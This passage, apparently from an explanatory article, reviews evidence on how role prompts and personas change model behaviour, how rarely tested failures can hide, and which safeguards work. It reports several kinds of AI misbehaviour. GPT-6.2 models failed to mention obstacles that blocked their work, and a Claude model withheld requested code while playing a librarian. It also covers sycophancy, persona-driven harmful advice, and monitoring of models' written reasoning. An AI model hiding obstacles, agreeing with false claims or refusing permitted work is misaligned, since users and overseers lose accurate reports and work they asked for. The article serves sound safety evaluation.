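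A newer model can be better than its predecessor in some respects and worse in others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models released in November 2026 took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A developer who didn't have to ask one model to report such obstacles may have to ask the next one.

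### Evidence that some behaviour holds steady

These failures don't mean that every role prompt endangers a model's other behaviour. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They turned TruthfulQA questions into false claims that a user states confidently, and counted how often a model agreed instead of correcting them. The personas were short descriptions of five personality traits, plus a skeptic who questions assumptions and prefers correctness to politeness.

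| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Openness | 15% | 45% |
| Conscientiousness | 15% | 40% |
| Extraversion | 15% | 50% |
| Agreeableness | 15% | 35% |
| Neuroticism | 20% | 45% |
| Skeptic | 15% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Claude has a high "alignment floor" and that Nova has none. The floor is the level of good behaviour that a model keeps whatever persona it is given. They recommend measuring it before letting users customise a model's personality.

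The experiment spread its 1,800 runs over two models, five tasks and nine conditions, so each percentage in the table represents only 20 answers. Claude's 15% is 3 answers out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%. Six of Claude's conditions produced 3 sycophantic answers and the other produced 4. Independent answers would normally vary more than that, so the same few claims probably misled Claude every time. The similarity between conditions is good evidence that the personas made little difference on these 20 claims, but it doesn't show how Claude would respond to other claims or other kinds of pressure.

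The evidence that personas harmed Nova is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues report p-values of 0.17 for extraversion and 0.046 for the skeptic, but these match one-sided tests. Tests for a change in either direction give about 0.33 and 0.09. They rely more on the finding that all five traits raised the rate, which they say would happen by chance 3.1% of the time. That figure treats the five results as independent coin tosses, but all five are compared with the same baseline of 6 answers out of 20. If personas had no effect, the baseline would still be the lowest of the six rates about one time in six.

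Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the personas' effects on the two models (0.006) and concluded that developers have to test each model separately. The advice is sound, but samples of 20 would hide much of any real correlation, and both models got every arithmetic problem right, so that task could not be used to detect persona effects. Zhou and colleagues, with much more data, found that persona effects partly carried over between models.

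A model can also take on an identity without adopting its values. In *Personascope* (June 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured how fully models identify and speak as a persona, and how far their answers shift towards harm. They tested the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B. Most combinations that scored high for identity scored low for harm.

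The persona's effect depended heavily on how the prompt presented it. GPT-4.1 called itself Voldemort when the prompt contained 32 biographical examples, but it refused to advise a leader on silencing critical journalists. With a two-sentence system prompt, it introduced itself in much the same way but gave the advice. Llama also became more harmful when a system prompt cast it as Voldemort. Claude mostly kept its assistant identity, scoring 0.35 for adopting a persona from a system prompt, compared with 0.96 for Llama.

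A persona with a low harm score may still change some of a model's values. Five of the score's six components measure refusals and alignment, so a persona that made a model more frugal or more religious could still score close to zero. The results also depended on wording, with one measure falling from 0.80 to 0.00 when Berczi and colleagues replaced a leading question with an open one. They used the open versions for their main results, but most of those results rest on eight samples per question.

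A model that resists villain roles can still be influenced by other roles. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the librarian role so closely that it withheld code the prompt had asked for. A model may treat "Voldemort" as a request to resist but accept "librarian" as a fair description of its job.

Sometimes a prompt corrects a fault left by training. OpenAI reports that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced how often the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles. The company could establish this by comparing the models' reports with and without the instructions, without knowing which attention heads were involved. A tested prompt can therefore be useful even if no one understands how it works, though how far to trust it depends on the test.

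### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a developer runs a prompt n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million calls |
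|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A prompt that passes 300 runs may never fail, or it may fail 10,000 times in a million calls, and the test can't show which. The developer would need about three million runs without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

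The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones users will send. A developer who runs each of ten questions 30 times learns a lot about those ten questions and little about any others. Suppose some questions always trigger the failure. Even if none of the ten does, as many as 26% of all questions plausibly could. Running 300 different questions once each without a failure would lower that limit to 1%. Deterministic inference makes a failure easier to reproduce, but running one prompt 300 times with the same seed gives only one independent observation.

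Tests can miss a serious fault that appears only in rare situations. Suppose one post in 1,000 comes from a hateful thread, and a prompt like Grok's produces an offensive reply to half of those posts. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, so a test on 300 randomly chosen posts would miss the problem 86% of the time. A test on 20 posts from hateful threads would almost certainly expose it. Developers can therefore find faults with far fewer tests by choosing difficult inputs than by adding ordinary ones, although they can't tell from the failure rate on difficult inputs how often users will see a failure.

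An average failure rate is less useful when users look for weaknesses. If one phrasing in 100,000 defeats a prompt, random testing will probably miss it, but someone who finds it can use it every time and share it. The refusals in *Personascope* are therefore only modest reassurance. Two personas that Berczi and colleagues took from other people's work each refused all 40 harmful requests. A failure rate of up to 7% is still plausible for requests of that kind, and the rate could be higher for requests designed to get through.

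A result also applies only to the wording, model and settings tested. Replies within a conversation are not independent of each other, so each long conversation counts as one test, and 300 tests of 30 turns each require 9,000 replies.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is to describe the wanted behaviour instead of naming someone who might have it. "List every factual claim you changed" gives a developer something to count, whereas "You are a careful editor" leaves open what a careful editor does. The Codex instructions are the best evidence for this approach. The skeptic persona on Nova also supports it, because its description includes an instruction not to accept claims at face value, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The conscientious persona included an instruction to double-check everything, and Nova's sycophancy rate with it was 40%, so a general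 request for care may not be specific enough.

However, Zhang and colleagues tested only false claims. A model that rejected everything a user said would have scored perfectly, and a model playing a skeptic might reject some true claims too. Zhang and colleagues suggest placing skeptical instructions underneath whatever personality a user chooses, but they haven't tested the combination.

Prompts that describe behaviour can also have side effects. Anthropic's length limit named a behaviour precisely, and two of the three lines that xAI blamed were instructions about how to reply. A specific instruction gives the developer a clear target for testing, but they still have to check for changes in everything else that matters, including whether the model does the task at all.

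Retesting after every change deals with the problem of new models. After the length limit failed, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continuing its line-by-line ablations. Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model. The company also plans a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. It hasn't shown that these measures prevent failures, but the ablation found a line that weeks of ordinary testing had missed.

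A gradual release also tests a new prompt on real inputs. If a product handles a million calls a day, giving the prompt to 1% of them tests it on 10,000 calls. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 calls would appear about ten times on the first day, though someone would still have to notice it. Neumann and colleagues recommend recording who changed a prompt, when and why, along with a plan for undoing the change. Such records would have shortened the search in both the Grok and the Claude Code cases.

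Checks outside the model don't depend on it following instructions, and they work best for rules that software can verify, such as a word limit. In Ji and colleagues' test, a model with a role prompt typically met every constraint about 55% of the time. If software checked each answer and allowed up to three attempts, that success rate would rise to about 91%, provided the attempts were independent. It would rise much less if the model kept making the same mistake.

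Judging whether an answer is harmful or misleading is harder, and the check will make errors. Suppose a prompt fails in 1% of a million calls and a second model catches 95% of the failures. Then 500 bad answers get through instead of 10,000. If the second model also wrongly blocks 1% of the good answers, users lose 9,900 of them, slightly more than the 9,500 bad answers it stops. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

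The most dependable way to prevent an AI agent from taking an action is to withhold the means. An agent without access to a company's email can't send a message to its customers, however it interprets its role. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes combining such barriers with monitoring. The company isolates the model more strictly during development, monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment test before staff may use a new model. Monitoring written reasoning will become less dependable as models do more of their work without writing it out, but isolation doesn't have that weakness.

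Training the behaviour into the model can produce the largest changes, as the fall from 48% to zero in OpenAI's test suggests, but that test compared two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one training method. Similarly, *The Alignment Floor* doesn't prove that alignment training made Claude steady, since Claude and Nova differ in many other ways. Training also has side effects. For example, models trained to write insecure code misbehaved in other ways too. Most developers who write system prompts can't retrain the model they use or apply activation capping, which requires access to the model's internals.

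A tested prompt is usually enough to control tone, format or emphasis, because an occasional lapse does little harm and the developer can correct it quickly. If an agent can delete files or spend money, 300 runs without a failure are far too few to justify relying on the prompt alone, and the developer should first limit what the agent can do.
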